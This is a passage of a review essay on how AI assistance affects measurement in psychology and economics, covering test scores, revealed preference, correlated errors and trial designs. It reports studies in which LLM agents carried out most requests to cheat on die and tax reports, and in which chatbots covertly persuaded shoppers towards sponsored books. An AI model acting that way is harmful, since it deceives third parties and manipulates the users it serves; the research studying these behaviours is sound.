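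The main weakness of System 0 is its breadth. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues say that its boundaries vary with the technology, the situation and the user's skills. Newspapers, too, have always selected what people read. The researchers reply that newspapers don't adapt continuously to each reader, which is a real difference but seems to be one of degree.

Riva proposes testing System 0 by letting people get used to AI filtering and then taking it away. A drop in performance would show that they depended on it, but people also depend on ordinary tools such as paper maps. A more informative experiment would keep the available facts the same, secretly vary which ones the AI put first, and measure whether people's intuitions changed.

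Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also discuss Thinkframes, a proposal about groups rather than individuals. It treats AI systems such as social media feeds as shared environments that shape what many people notice and how they interpret it. This could help explain why people's ideas become more alike, but it is less useful for explaining how an individual solves a puzzle.

### Whether older theories are enough

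Psychologists may not need a new system. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues describe surrender as a new name for epistemic deference, the ordinary practice of accepting what someone else says without checking it, as when a patient accepts a diagnosis without following the doctor's reasoning. They expect that a confident human adviser who gave the same answers as Shaw and Nave's chatbot would produce much the same results.

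Jones and colleagues ran a related test with 386 Prolific participants. Some discussed reasoning questions with GPT-5 and others with another participant. The researchers assigned the positions that all advisers argued for, and did not tell the people receiving advice which kind of adviser they had. These people ended up agreeing with the LLM in 83% of conversations and with the human in 65%. Being right earlier helped the LLMs but not the humans. On the last question, people agreed with 90% of LLMs that had always been right and 55% of those that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

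The comparison was uneven because the human advisers were ordinary participants, often arguing against their own answers, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the LLM's. A doctor or a mathematics teacher would be a fairer match. People who mistook their human adviser for an AI were no easier to persuade than people who recognised a human. The LLM's advantage may therefore have come from what it wrote rather than from a special attitude to machines.

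Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) similarly found in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* that paid human advisers could steer people between two investment funds, but significantly less effectively than a chatbot. People evidently defer to both kinds of adviser, and so far the difference is one of degree.

Research on advice doesn't fully predict how people use a chatbot's answers. People usually give too little weight to advice, moving only about a third of the way from their own view towards the adviser's, according to research cited by Marcoccia and colleagues. In their own study, participants did nearly the opposite. Part of the reason may be that few people have a firm opinion on some of the questions, such as the colour of an animated turtle. Studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated aids, are a closer match. They found that people check these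 aids more carefully when they are accountable for the outcome, much as payment reduced reliance on the chatbot.

Rismanchian and colleagues make the best case for keeping surrender as a separate concept. They point out that calculators and search engines took over narrow parts of a task and did not produce the loss of knowledge that they found among mathematics students after ChatGPT's release. In their view, students using the older tools kept control of the reasoning, while those using generative AI could give it up. This is plausible, but the records show only how long students took and whether they were right, not how carefully they read ChatGPT's answers. A student who copies her homework from ChatGPT to save time may know that she hasn't done the reasoning, rather than mistake the AI's judgement for her own.

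On this evidence, psychologists should extend their theories to cover when people consult AI, how closely they check it and how they learn whether to trust it. Research on cognitive offloading, advice and automation already provides much of the theory they need. "System 3" is a useful reminder to record what the AI said and whether it was right, but the experiments don't show that it is a third kind of thinking alongside intuition and deliberation.

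### What a test score means when AI is available

AI can improve people's performance without changing what they can do alone. In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 adults to do eight sessions of puzzles, reading and other mental tasks over four weeks, with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT were faster or more accurate on several tasks. Everyone also took four parts of a standard intelligence test without AI before and after the four weeks, and the change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

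With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss of ability, and other studies have found that unaided performance can improve or decline after AI use. Still, the experiment shows why a score obtained with ChatGPT shouldn't count as a measure of someone's intelligence.

The distinction matters for any test that people can take with AI. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, separate effects *with* a technology, which are what a person achieves while using it, from effects *of* the technology, which remain when it is gone. They also give a mathematical account of how AI can make a test uninformative. They call the success rate that people can get by simply submitting the AI's own output the "AI floor". If *c* is the floor and *F* is a person's chance of answering correctly by herself, then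 her chance with AI is:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *F*

This has the same form as a standard model of guessing on multiple-choice tests, with the AI's answer in place of the guess. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and people use it only for questions they can't solve. A person who could solve 30% of the questions alone now gets 86% right, and one who could solve 70% gets 94%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 8.

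Each question then provides less information about the person's ability. Peh and colleagues show that this information is multiplied by 1 − *c*/*P*. For someone with a 50% chance of answering correctly alone, *P* is 0.9 and the multiplier is about 0.11, so the researcher would need about nine times as many questions to measure that person's ability as precisely.

The formula assumes that everyone who gets stuck uses the AI. When only some people do, as in an unsupervised online study, the effect can be worse because scores may rank people in the wrong order. Suppose Anna solves 60% of puzzles without help, while Beth could solve 30% on her own but copies every answer from an AI that is right 95% of the time. Beth scores 95% and Anna 60%, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that Beth is more reflective.

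AI use would also change how test scores relate to other traits. Shaw and Nave found that people's accuracy depended more on whether the AI was right if they trusted AI more. It depended less on this if they had higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or enjoyed effortful thinking. If people take the Cognitive Reflection Test with a good chatbot, a high score may partly reflect a willingness *not* to question an answer. A psychologist who then found a weaker link between reflection and intelligence might revise a theory because people had taken the test differently.

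Working well with AI may be a distinct ability. Peh and colleagues report that Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann separated people's ability when working alone from their ability when working with AI, and found that ability with AI is a distinct trait. Political scientists have made a similar distinction between recalling facts and finding them. A test of the ability to work with AI has to prevent people from passing just by submitting the AI's work. Peh and colleagues are developing such a test, called the SIAA Standard. After about 700 simulated runs, they found that a current model could overcome many familiar ways of making a task hard. When they tested the grading, one of the 155 candidates who simply copied the AI reached the passing standard.

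Comparisons between groups are also valid only if the test measures the same thing in each group, a condition called measurement invariance (*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, 2025). If students in one country take a reasoning test alone and students in another use chatbots, the difference in their average scores may reflect access to chatbots more than reasoning.

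Psychologists have standard ways to check for unfair questions, but hidden AI use could make them miss a problem. In one common method, they match people from two groups who have the same total score, then check whether the matched people do equally well on each question. This would reveal a problem if one group used AI on text questions but could not use it on questions with moving diagrams. But if AI helped that group equally on every question, it would raise their total scores, so psychologists would match them with more able unaided people and find nothing wrong.

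To detect help from AI, researchers need some questions that AI can't answer, or some participants they have watched working alone. American examiners already classify mathematics questions by whether a calculator is useful for answering them. Psychologists could do the same for AI, but they would have to reclassify their questions whenever a better model came out.

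## How would theories of choice in economics have to change?

Economists often study decisions that have no correct answer, such as which insurance to buy or how much to give to charity, so they treat what a person chooses as evidence of what she wants. Their standard theories also assume that attention is scarce, that different people's errors are largely unrelated, and that patterns of behaviour estimated from past data will hold when conditions change. AI assistance affects all four assumptions, though not equally.

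### Whose preference an assisted choice reveals

When a customer buys one insurance policy when she could have bought another, economists say she has revealed a preference for the one she bought. This lets them judge whether a change makes people better off without asking them how they feel. But the insurance customer described earlier took the policy ChatGPT recommended, so her choice may reflect the model's tendencies as well as her own tastes.

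A seller's interests can also shape the choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers use either a search page or a chatbot to choose a Kindle book to receive. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time by chance.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting the promotion |
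|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The sponsored books were picked at random, so the jump to 61.2% can't be due to their being better. An economist who took these choices as straightforward evidence of taste would badly overestimate the appeal of the sponsored books.

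Salvi and colleagues then offered everyone $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots generated real conviction. But the test shows only that persuaded readers valued their book above a dollar about as often as others did, not that they would have preferred it to the books the chatbot passed over. Most people took the dollar, so they can't have cared much which book they got.

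Advice doesn't always change what people do with money. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed the donations in the final sample of 572 people, which included the human advisers. People may already know roughly how generous they want to be, whereas few have a firm view on a catalogue of unfamiliar books.

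*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) develops a way to judge welfare when a person's choices conflict. It describes a choice by the available options and by its "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect what she picks but shouldn't count when someone evaluates the result. Examples include the time of the decision and which option is the default. One option is unambiguously chosen over another if she never picks the second when the first is available. Suppose the insurance customer picks policy A with ChatGPT and policy B without it. Neither policy is unambiguously chosen over the other, so her choices don't settle which is better for her.

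Bernheim and Rangel do allow economists to set aside a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. They mention American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the road and get hit by traffic from the right. No one would conclude from this that the visitors wanted to be hit. Similarly, if ChatGPT wrongly told the customer that policy B excludes theft, her choice of A is weak evidence of her preferences.

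Her unaided choice can fail this test too. She may have picked a policy without noticing that she would have to pay the first £500 of a claim, in which case her assisted choice is the better guide. So the framework gives no general reason to trust unaided choices more. Which choice to trust depends on what she understood each time, and an economist could check that by asking her what the two policies cover.

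### When an agent makes the choice

An AI agent can buy the policy as well as advise on it. Bernheim and Rangel think someone choosing for another person can usually use what that person would choose as a guide. If she would pick a red car over a green one, the chooser can use that preference because the colour means the same whoever chooses.

But people may also care who chooses. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) describes someone who can keep a prize or split it equally with a partner, and who splits it because he would feel guilty keeping it all. He might still be happier if somebody else gave him the whole prize, since he wouldn't be to blame. Asking him whether he wants to delegate the decision doesn't help, because he would feel responsible for that choice too. His own choices therefore can't show which split an agent should make for him.

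*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments and finds that people's apparent honesty depends heavily on how they delegate. In the first experiment, 597 people privately watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could gain by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When a machine did the reporting, the share who asked for honest reports was about 75% among people who had to give it an explicit rule for each roll, about 50% among those who picked example data to train it, and about 15% among those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results for those who did.

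Everyone faced the same dice and payments, but an economist who inferred a taste for honesty from the dial would get a very different answer from one who inferred it from the written rules. In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, the interface is an ancillary condition, and these choices don't reveal one stable preference.

However, the most alarming figure comes from the dial, not from a chatbot. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter, by their own account, asked for some cheating, a share similar to that with explicit rules. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked human agents to. In a similar experiment on reporting income for tax, participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

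The agents differed much more than the instructions did. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. In the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of these requests, and Llama 3.3 79%. In the tax task, the models complied about 60% of the time. Explicitly forbidding false reports at the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance more than the other warnings did. All four models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. The problem for revealed preference remains, because two people with identical wishes could get different results if one person's agent refuses and the other's doesn't.

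The agent may also add preferences of its own. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that several models chose among investments fairly consistently, but often weighted identical portfolios differently when the portfolios' labels or positions changed. If an investor delegates to such a model, her portfolio will partly reflect this quirk, which she may not know about.

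Economists can still learn something from how people respond to an agent's choices. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a theoretical paper on taxing people whose agents decide how much they work, uses overrides, audits and stated preferences to bound how far the outcome could be from what the person wanted. These bounds work like the worst-case bounds for the health quiz. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases, and the customer checks 20 of them and returns 3. If she returns everything she checks and doesn't want, then between 3 and 83 of the purchases were unwanted, since she didn't check the other 80. If she picked the 20 at random, the best estimate is 15.

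### When to ask and when to check

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people have limited time and ability to calculate, so they often settle for an option that is good enough. Christopher Sims later developed rational inattention, a formal theory in which people decide how much information to take in by weighing its value against the effort of processing it. An AI assistant greatly reduces the effort of searching and calculating. But its answer may be wrong, and *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) points out that checking still takes considerable effort even though producing plausible text now takes almost none.

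A small model shows when each step is worthwhile. Let *L* be the loss from choosing the wrong policy. Thinking it through alone takes the customer effort *k* and gives the right answer with probability *q*. Asking an assistant costs *c*, and its advice is right with probability *p*. Checking the advice costs *v* and catches a share *d* of the errors. Suppose for now that she corrects every error she catches and never rejects good advice.

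| What she does | Expected cost | With the figures below |
|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | *k* + (1 − *q*) × *L* | £30 |
| Asks and follows | *c* + (1 − *p*) × *L* | £11 |
| Asks and checks | *c* + *v* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *L* | £8 |

The figures are for a hypothetical case in which a wrong choice costs £100, thinking costs £10, asking the assistant costs £1 and checking its answer costs £5. The person choosing is right 80% of the time alone, the assistant is right 90% of the time, and checking catches 80% of the assistant's errors.

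Asking the assistant and following its answer is better than deciding alone when *c* < *k* + (*p* − *q*) × *L*, so she can benefit from asking an assistant that is somewhat less accurate than she is if it saves enough effort. Checking the answer is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *v*, which here means when a mistake would cost more than £62.50. For smaller stakes, what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender is the cheapest option.

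Now suppose a new model is right 95% of the time. Checking would save her only £4 on average, less than the £5 it costs, so she stops. She ends up with the wrong policy 5% of the time, compared with 2% when she was checking a worse assistant. Her total expected cost still falls from £8 to £6, because she no longer pays for checking. An economist who counted only her mistakes would wrongly conclude that the better assistant had harmed her.

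This result depends partly on the assumption that people either check fully or not at all. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, let people acquire as much or as little information as they like, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty the information removes. They prove that AI advice can then lower the average quality of decisions if the world has three or more possible relevant states, but not if it has only two, such as "ill" and "well".

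In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients. Treatment is worth 3 units to the 10% who are severely ill and 1 unit to the 30% at low risk, but it harms the other 60% by 3 units each. Without AI, the doctor does best to run enough tests to treat about 86% of the severe cases, 44% of the low-risk patients and 1% of those it would harm. The average benefit is about 0.36 per patient. If an AI identifies every severe case with certainty, the doctor treats them all, but testing the remaining patients is no longer worth the effort, so she treats none of them. The average benefit falls to 0.30 (0.1 × 3).

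The doctor saves effort worth about 0.24 per patient, so she gains overall while her patients lose slightly. A shopper who does her own checking bears both the effort and the result, and may be happy to accept a slightly worse result for less effort. These results assume an ideally rational person who knows how reliable the advice is. Someone who overrates her assistant will check too little even by the model's standard.

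People can also check too much. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. An LLM served as an adviser that suggested offers in one game, a coach that commented on players' own offers in another, and a delegate that could make the offers itself in a third. Players decided on each turn whether to use it.

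The LLM's proposals created more total value than the players' own in all three games. But players with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored its suggestions, and only access to the delegate significantly increased the groups' total gains. Yet 44% of participants preferred the adviser and only 19% the delegate. They may have valued control, which the points in the game don't measure. They also had limited reason to delegate, since the evidence that it helped the delegating player was only suggestive, and part of the benefit went to others. Players not using the LLM gained 21.6% more when someone else delegated.

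### Why 1,000 choices can count as 91

In common models of consumer choice, the value a customer places on a product is its average appeal plus a personal error term. The error covers moods, oversights and tastes that the economist can't see. Economists often assume that one customer's error is unrelated to another's, so that the errors largely cancel out across many customers. If many customers consult the same AI model, they may share its errors.

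The loss of information can be large even when the correlation looks trivial. If any two of *n* choices have errors with correlation *r*, together they carry as much information about the average as this number of independent choices:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

For 1,000 choices and a correlation of 0.01, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.01) = 1,000 / 10.99, or about 91. The margin of error on a 50% market share grows from about 3 percentage points to about 10. Collecting more data hardly helps, because even a million such choices carry no more information than 100 independent ones.

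A little copying is enough to produce a correlation of 0.01. Suppose a tenth of customers buy whatever one model recommends and the rest decide independently. The chance that two randomly chosen customers both follow the model, and so make the same error, is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If 1,000 people are choosing between two equally good insurers, the recommended one will get about 550 customers and the other about 450.

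Economists already know that adverts and reviews can sway many customers at once, and some of their models include a term for whatever raises a product's appeal to everyone. That term would capture the effect of a chatbot's recommendation and keep the margin of error accurate. But an economist who interpreted the term as quality would attribute 50 extra customers to the insurer's quality when they came because of the chatbot. Shared advice can also do harm. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites a result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that total welfare can fall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any alternative they have.

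Using several models may not restore much independence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

The 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcomes are the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. The models Spiro tested are also about two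 years old.

Spiro found no clear sign that people had absorbed these errors. After ChatGPT's release, the crowd's predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus moved an estimated 2.3% of the way towards the LLMs' predictions, once Spiro allowed for movement towards the truth (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%). However, he used the first prediction recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and few forecasters can have relied on it. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the LLMs, so had little reason to copy them.

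People who delegate to the same kind of agent can still get different outcomes. For *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for AI agents that negotiated the price of a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Everyone earned more by getting a larger share, so differences in taste should not have mattered. Yet the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. The wording of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation, and participants' measured characteristics, such as gender and personality, for about 17%.

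Imas and colleagues gave people examples of good and bad instructions and let them test their agents as often as they liked. A short instruction like "get me a good price" reflects much less of the person who wrote it, and the result presumably depends more on the model. Correlated errors are therefore a greater danger when people ask a model the same short question than when they give it a detailed strategy.

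### Whether old estimates still hold

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised the common practice of predicting a policy's effects from past behaviour, because such estimates may fail when people have reason to behave differently. This is known as the Lucas critique. For example, economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But people set wages and prices according to the inflation they expect, so when policy changes, they change how they decide, and the old pattern can break down.

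AI assistants give them such a reason. Suppose that 20% of an energy company's customers compare suppliers after a £50 price rise, and half of those switch. The company loses 10% of its customers. If assistants later do the comparing for 80% of customers, and half of them still switch, the company will lose 40% after the same price rise. An economist who had estimated only the overall 10% loss, and not the two rates behind it, would underestimate the new loss by a factor of four.

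Lucas's followers would tell the economist to estimate the parts that stay fixed, which here might be how often people compare and how often they switch after comparing. That is better, but the switching rate may also change. If the people who never used to compare care less about price, and only a quarter of them switch, the loss is 25% (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.25). Companies will respond too. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to lower the costs of searching and making contracts, but also to cause congestion and lead sellers to obscure their prices. They consider the net effect on welfare an open question.

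Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how much results can change when the model changes. For a week, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, who could not intervene once trading had begun. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for comparison, in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either the stronger Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5.

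For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The employees had given their instructions only once, so the difference in price does not reflect how much anyone wanted the bicycle. Many of them could not tell which model had served them better. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

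Imas and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Instructions mattered a lot, and better models made little difference. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after Anthropic adjusted for those sellers' higher asking prices. The two results may be compatible, because Anthropic's employees explained what they wanted in an interview of under ten minutes, while the car negotiators wrote and tested whole strategies. Neither result is enough to show whether instructions or models will matter more in ordinary shopping.

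Some AI-assisted choices already appear in market data. Mastercard and Visa have launched services that let agents make payments, and PayPal has released tools for the same purpose, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 23% of American consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) used records of people's conversations, searches and browsing, and found that assistants can send users to brands they had not engaged with before. The researchers withheld the sample size, which makes the result hard to assess. But economists who use recent sales figures to study how people shop are probably already studying assisted choices, even if they don't intend to.

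### When an LLM plays the customer

In many studies of AI and economic choice, an LLM replaces the human customer or worker, so these studies are a poor guide to what people do with an assistant. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested LLMs in a game where players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. In the first round, eight of the eleven models with complete data contributed about as much as people do, but by the last round none did. People's contributions usually decline as the game goes on, but seven of the models contributed more at the end than at the start.

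*When Shippers Become Algorithms* describes another such difference. In coordination games, LLMs kept giving similar answers even when the payoffs rewarded variety, while people learned to differ. This matters for people who hand the entire decision to an agent, but it doesn't show that people who only ask for advice will stop differing from each other. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a study of shopping agents with simulated customers, rightly says that Salvi and colleagues provide evidence about human behaviour and that its own experiment does not.

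*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,552 people played games of fairness, trust and cooperation with a human or an LLM. People tended to hand their decisions to the LLM when nobody disclosed its involvement. An economist measuring how cooperative people are would therefore need to know which of them made their own moves.

### Whether existing economics is enough

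A more conservative economist could reply that little of this is new. People have always taken advice from brokers, estate agents and sales staff, some of whom earn a commission for steering customers. Principal–agent theory describes what happens when someone (the principal) relies on another party (the agent) who knows more or wants something different. Salvi's persuasive chatbot is like a salesman on commission. Rational inattention covers the decision whether to check its claims, and a shared recommendation is like an advertising campaign.

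Existing methods can also work when customers never look at all their options. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) proves that a standard formula for how much a price change costs consumers still holds, even if the economist can't see which options they considered. If an assistant always shows the same three insurers, the economist can use the formula as before. But the proof assumes that price does not affect which options each customer considers. An assistant that drops an insurer from its list when its premium rises would violate that assumption, and so would the one that made more energy customers compare suppliers.

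Principal–agent theory also needs some adjustment. Economists usually ask how to reward an agent so that it serves the principal, but a customer can't offer ChatGPT a commission. Imas and colleagues treat the customer's instruction as the contract. This contract is always incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation, and the model fills the gaps according to objectives that the customer can't inspect. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites research in which people exploited LLM negotiators through persistence and carefully worded messages, and the models gave way where a person would have held out. A human agent's conscience can matter too, as Köbis and colleagues found when most human agents refused to cheat. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) lists as an open question which institutions markets will need once AI agents are common.

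The conservative reply is largely right about theory. Economists can already model bad advice, the effort of checking it and shared influences, and none of the experiments here requires a new account of preference. The reply is weaker on the data used in those models. An insurer's sales records may show that 550 people bought its policy, but that total could come from 550 separate decisions, or from 450 separate decisions and one recommendation that the other 100 people followed. To tell these apart, an economist needs the same records of AI use as a survey researcher, and also needs to know whether the customer or an AI agent made the purchase.

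## How can one study measure both unaided and assisted behaviour?

Sales records can't show who had help from AI, but researchers running a new study can decide in advance who may use it and record what happens. They can assign people to groups that work with or without AI, or let everyone take part from home and randomly vary only the instructions.

### An experiment with three arms

Suppose the health service recruits 1,500 adults for its quiz and randomly assigns 500 to each of three groups, which experimenters call arms.

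| Arm | What the average score estimates | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, under supervision | What people can answer unaided today | Rooms, invigilators and people who refuse to take part |
| One assistant, provided and logged | What people achieve when they have that assistant | Software, model fees and privacy safeguards |
| Participants' own tools | What people achieve with the AI they normally use | Incomplete records and a mixture of models |

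The difference between the no-AI arm and the provided-assistant arm is the effect of offering that assistant. Comparing the provided-assistant arm with the own-tools arm shows whether the provided assistant is a fair substitute for what people normally use. If those two arms average 75 and 74, later studies can probably rely on the logged assistant alone, but not if they average 75 and 62. People may consult an assistant more readily when it is already on the page than when they have to open an app. Participants in the own-tools arm are still taking a paid quiz, so researchers need other evidence, such as donated chat histories, on how often people consult an assistant at home.

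If only the no-AI group comes to a supervised room, the comparison mixes the effect of AI with the effect of being watched. Testing everyone in the same room, and letting the own-tools group keep their phones, separates these effects better. For the same reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the no-AI group an identical screen with the AI features switched off. But the own-tools group is then no longer at home, so the health service might test half of that group at home and half in the room.

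Trials of this general kind are feasible for health questions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) reported a preregistered randomised study in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Keeping AI out of the no-AI arm is harder than it sounds. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests of AI in chemistry and biology, points out that search engines increasingly include AI, so a group with ordinary internet access may get AI help without seeking it. In studies that last several days, participants may also use a chatbot after hours. A supervised ten-minute quiz avoids after-hours use, but the health service would still have to block search engines or accept AI summaries as part of searching.

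People may also refuse to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found this in a trial with 57 experienced software developers. The developers listed more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

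Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on eight tasks and 60% on two others of the same length, an average of 20%. If a developer withholds the last two from a trial, it will find a saving of only 10%. In early 2025, METR found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. In a later trial, developers from the earlier study took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Neither result was statistically clear, and METR thinks both probably understate the time saved. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the bias.

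Few people will refuse a short health quiz because they can't use ChatGPT, but those who do will presumably be the heaviest users. Researchers should therefore ask people to agree to any arm of the study before assigning them to one, and report how many then drop out of each. Researchers can also set the tasks themselves, which is one of the alternatives METR is considering. This stops participants from withholding tasks, but makes the work less like their own.

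### Providing and logging an assistant

Researchers can now put a chatbot inside an online survey. *DiSCoKit* (Banks, Stromer-Galley and colleagues, 2026) describes free software for doing this in Qualtrics. When a participant reaches the chat page, the survey passes her anonymous ID and experimental group to a program on the researchers' server. The program opens a chat window, sends her messages to an LLM together with hidden instructions called a system prompt, and returns the replies. It stores each message with her ID, her group, the time and the parts of the system prompt in use.

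The LLM does not store the conversation, so the program resends the earlier messages with each new one. This lets researchers change the instructions halfway through without the participant noticing. In the health quiz, the assistant could explain its answers for the first five questions and give only the answers for the rest.

Banks and colleagues used the software in an experiment where people wrote a short rhyming poem with an AI that was instructed to insert Japanese script as a mistake. The software logged every exchange in 218 sessions, but the AI failed to behave as instructed in 16 (about 7%). Researchers therefore can't fully control an assistant they provide, and they have to read the logs to find out what each participant received. The team advises running at least 15 trial conversations for each experimental group before a study starts.

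For the quiz, the health service would need to record at least the following:

- the model and its exact version, with the settings and the system prompt
- the whole conversation, with times
- which arm each person was in and whether she actually used AI
- her answer before and after the advice, at least for some questions

Asking participants for an answer both before and after they see the assistant's advice shows whether they followed it. Suppose a participant first says one should call a doctor after five days of fever, the assistant says three, and she settles on four. She has moved half of the way to the assistant's answer, (5 − 4) / (5 − 3). If she had said three both times, her final answer alone would have wrongly suggested that she followed the advice. But asking for a first answer may make people think harder than they would at home, so it is better to ask only a random half of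 participants for one.

The version matters because a provider may update a model during a study, so that early and late participants receive different treatments. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of AI assistance. Of the nine difficulties they identified, they considered only model updates specific to LLMs. Using a fixed snapshot of a model keeps the study consistent, but the snapshot soon becomes outdated. Researchers also sometimes choose an older model for practical reasons. Banks and colleagues switched to GPT-4o because the newer model they had piloted was too slow for a five-minute task.

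A snapshot also makes the assistant less like the one people have at home. A parent's own ChatGPT may have stored her child's age and medicines, while the survey assistant has only what she types that day. She should also know that researchers will read the conversation, which may put her off asking about anything embarrassing. The own-tools arm is the only check on these differences. Afterwards, its participants could donate the relevant part of their chat histories, as the workers studied by Sehgal and colleagues did, though some will decline.

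### Randomly permitting AI

Researchers can also tell a random half of participants that they may use AI and ask the other half not to. This is cheaper because it needs no room or special software. Not everyone will comply, but the method allows for that. Statisticians call it a randomised-encouragement design because researchers randomise what they encourage participants to do, rather than what participants actually do.

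In a hypothetical version of the quiz, scored out of 100, 60% of the people with permission use an LLM and the group averages 74. Of the people asked not to use one, 5% do so anyway, and that group averages 52. Permission therefore raised the average by 22 points and the rate of use by 55 percentage points. If the extra use caused the whole increase, the effect per user is:

(74 − 52) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 22 / 0.55 = 40 points

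Comparing users with non-users directly would be simpler but misleading, because people who ask for help may know less to begin with. The calculation avoids this by comparing whole groups that chance made alike. It needs several assumptions:

- Permission affects scores only by changing who uses AI.
- Nobody is so contrary as to use AI only when asked not to.
- One participant's use doesn't affect another's score.
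- The figures of 60% and 5% are accurate.

Under these assumptions, 40 points is the average effect for the 55% of people whose use depends on permission. It is not a direct estimate of the effect for the 5% who use AI regardless or the 40% who never do. If the effect is also 40 points for the 5%, their use added 2 points to the second group's average (0.05 × 40), so the unaided score is 52 − 2 = 50. If 40% of people would use AI on such questions in everyday life, and they also gain 40 points each, the everyday score is 50 + 0.40 × 40 = 66. The experiment then yields both the unaided and everyday scores, though the rate of everyday AI use has to come from another source.

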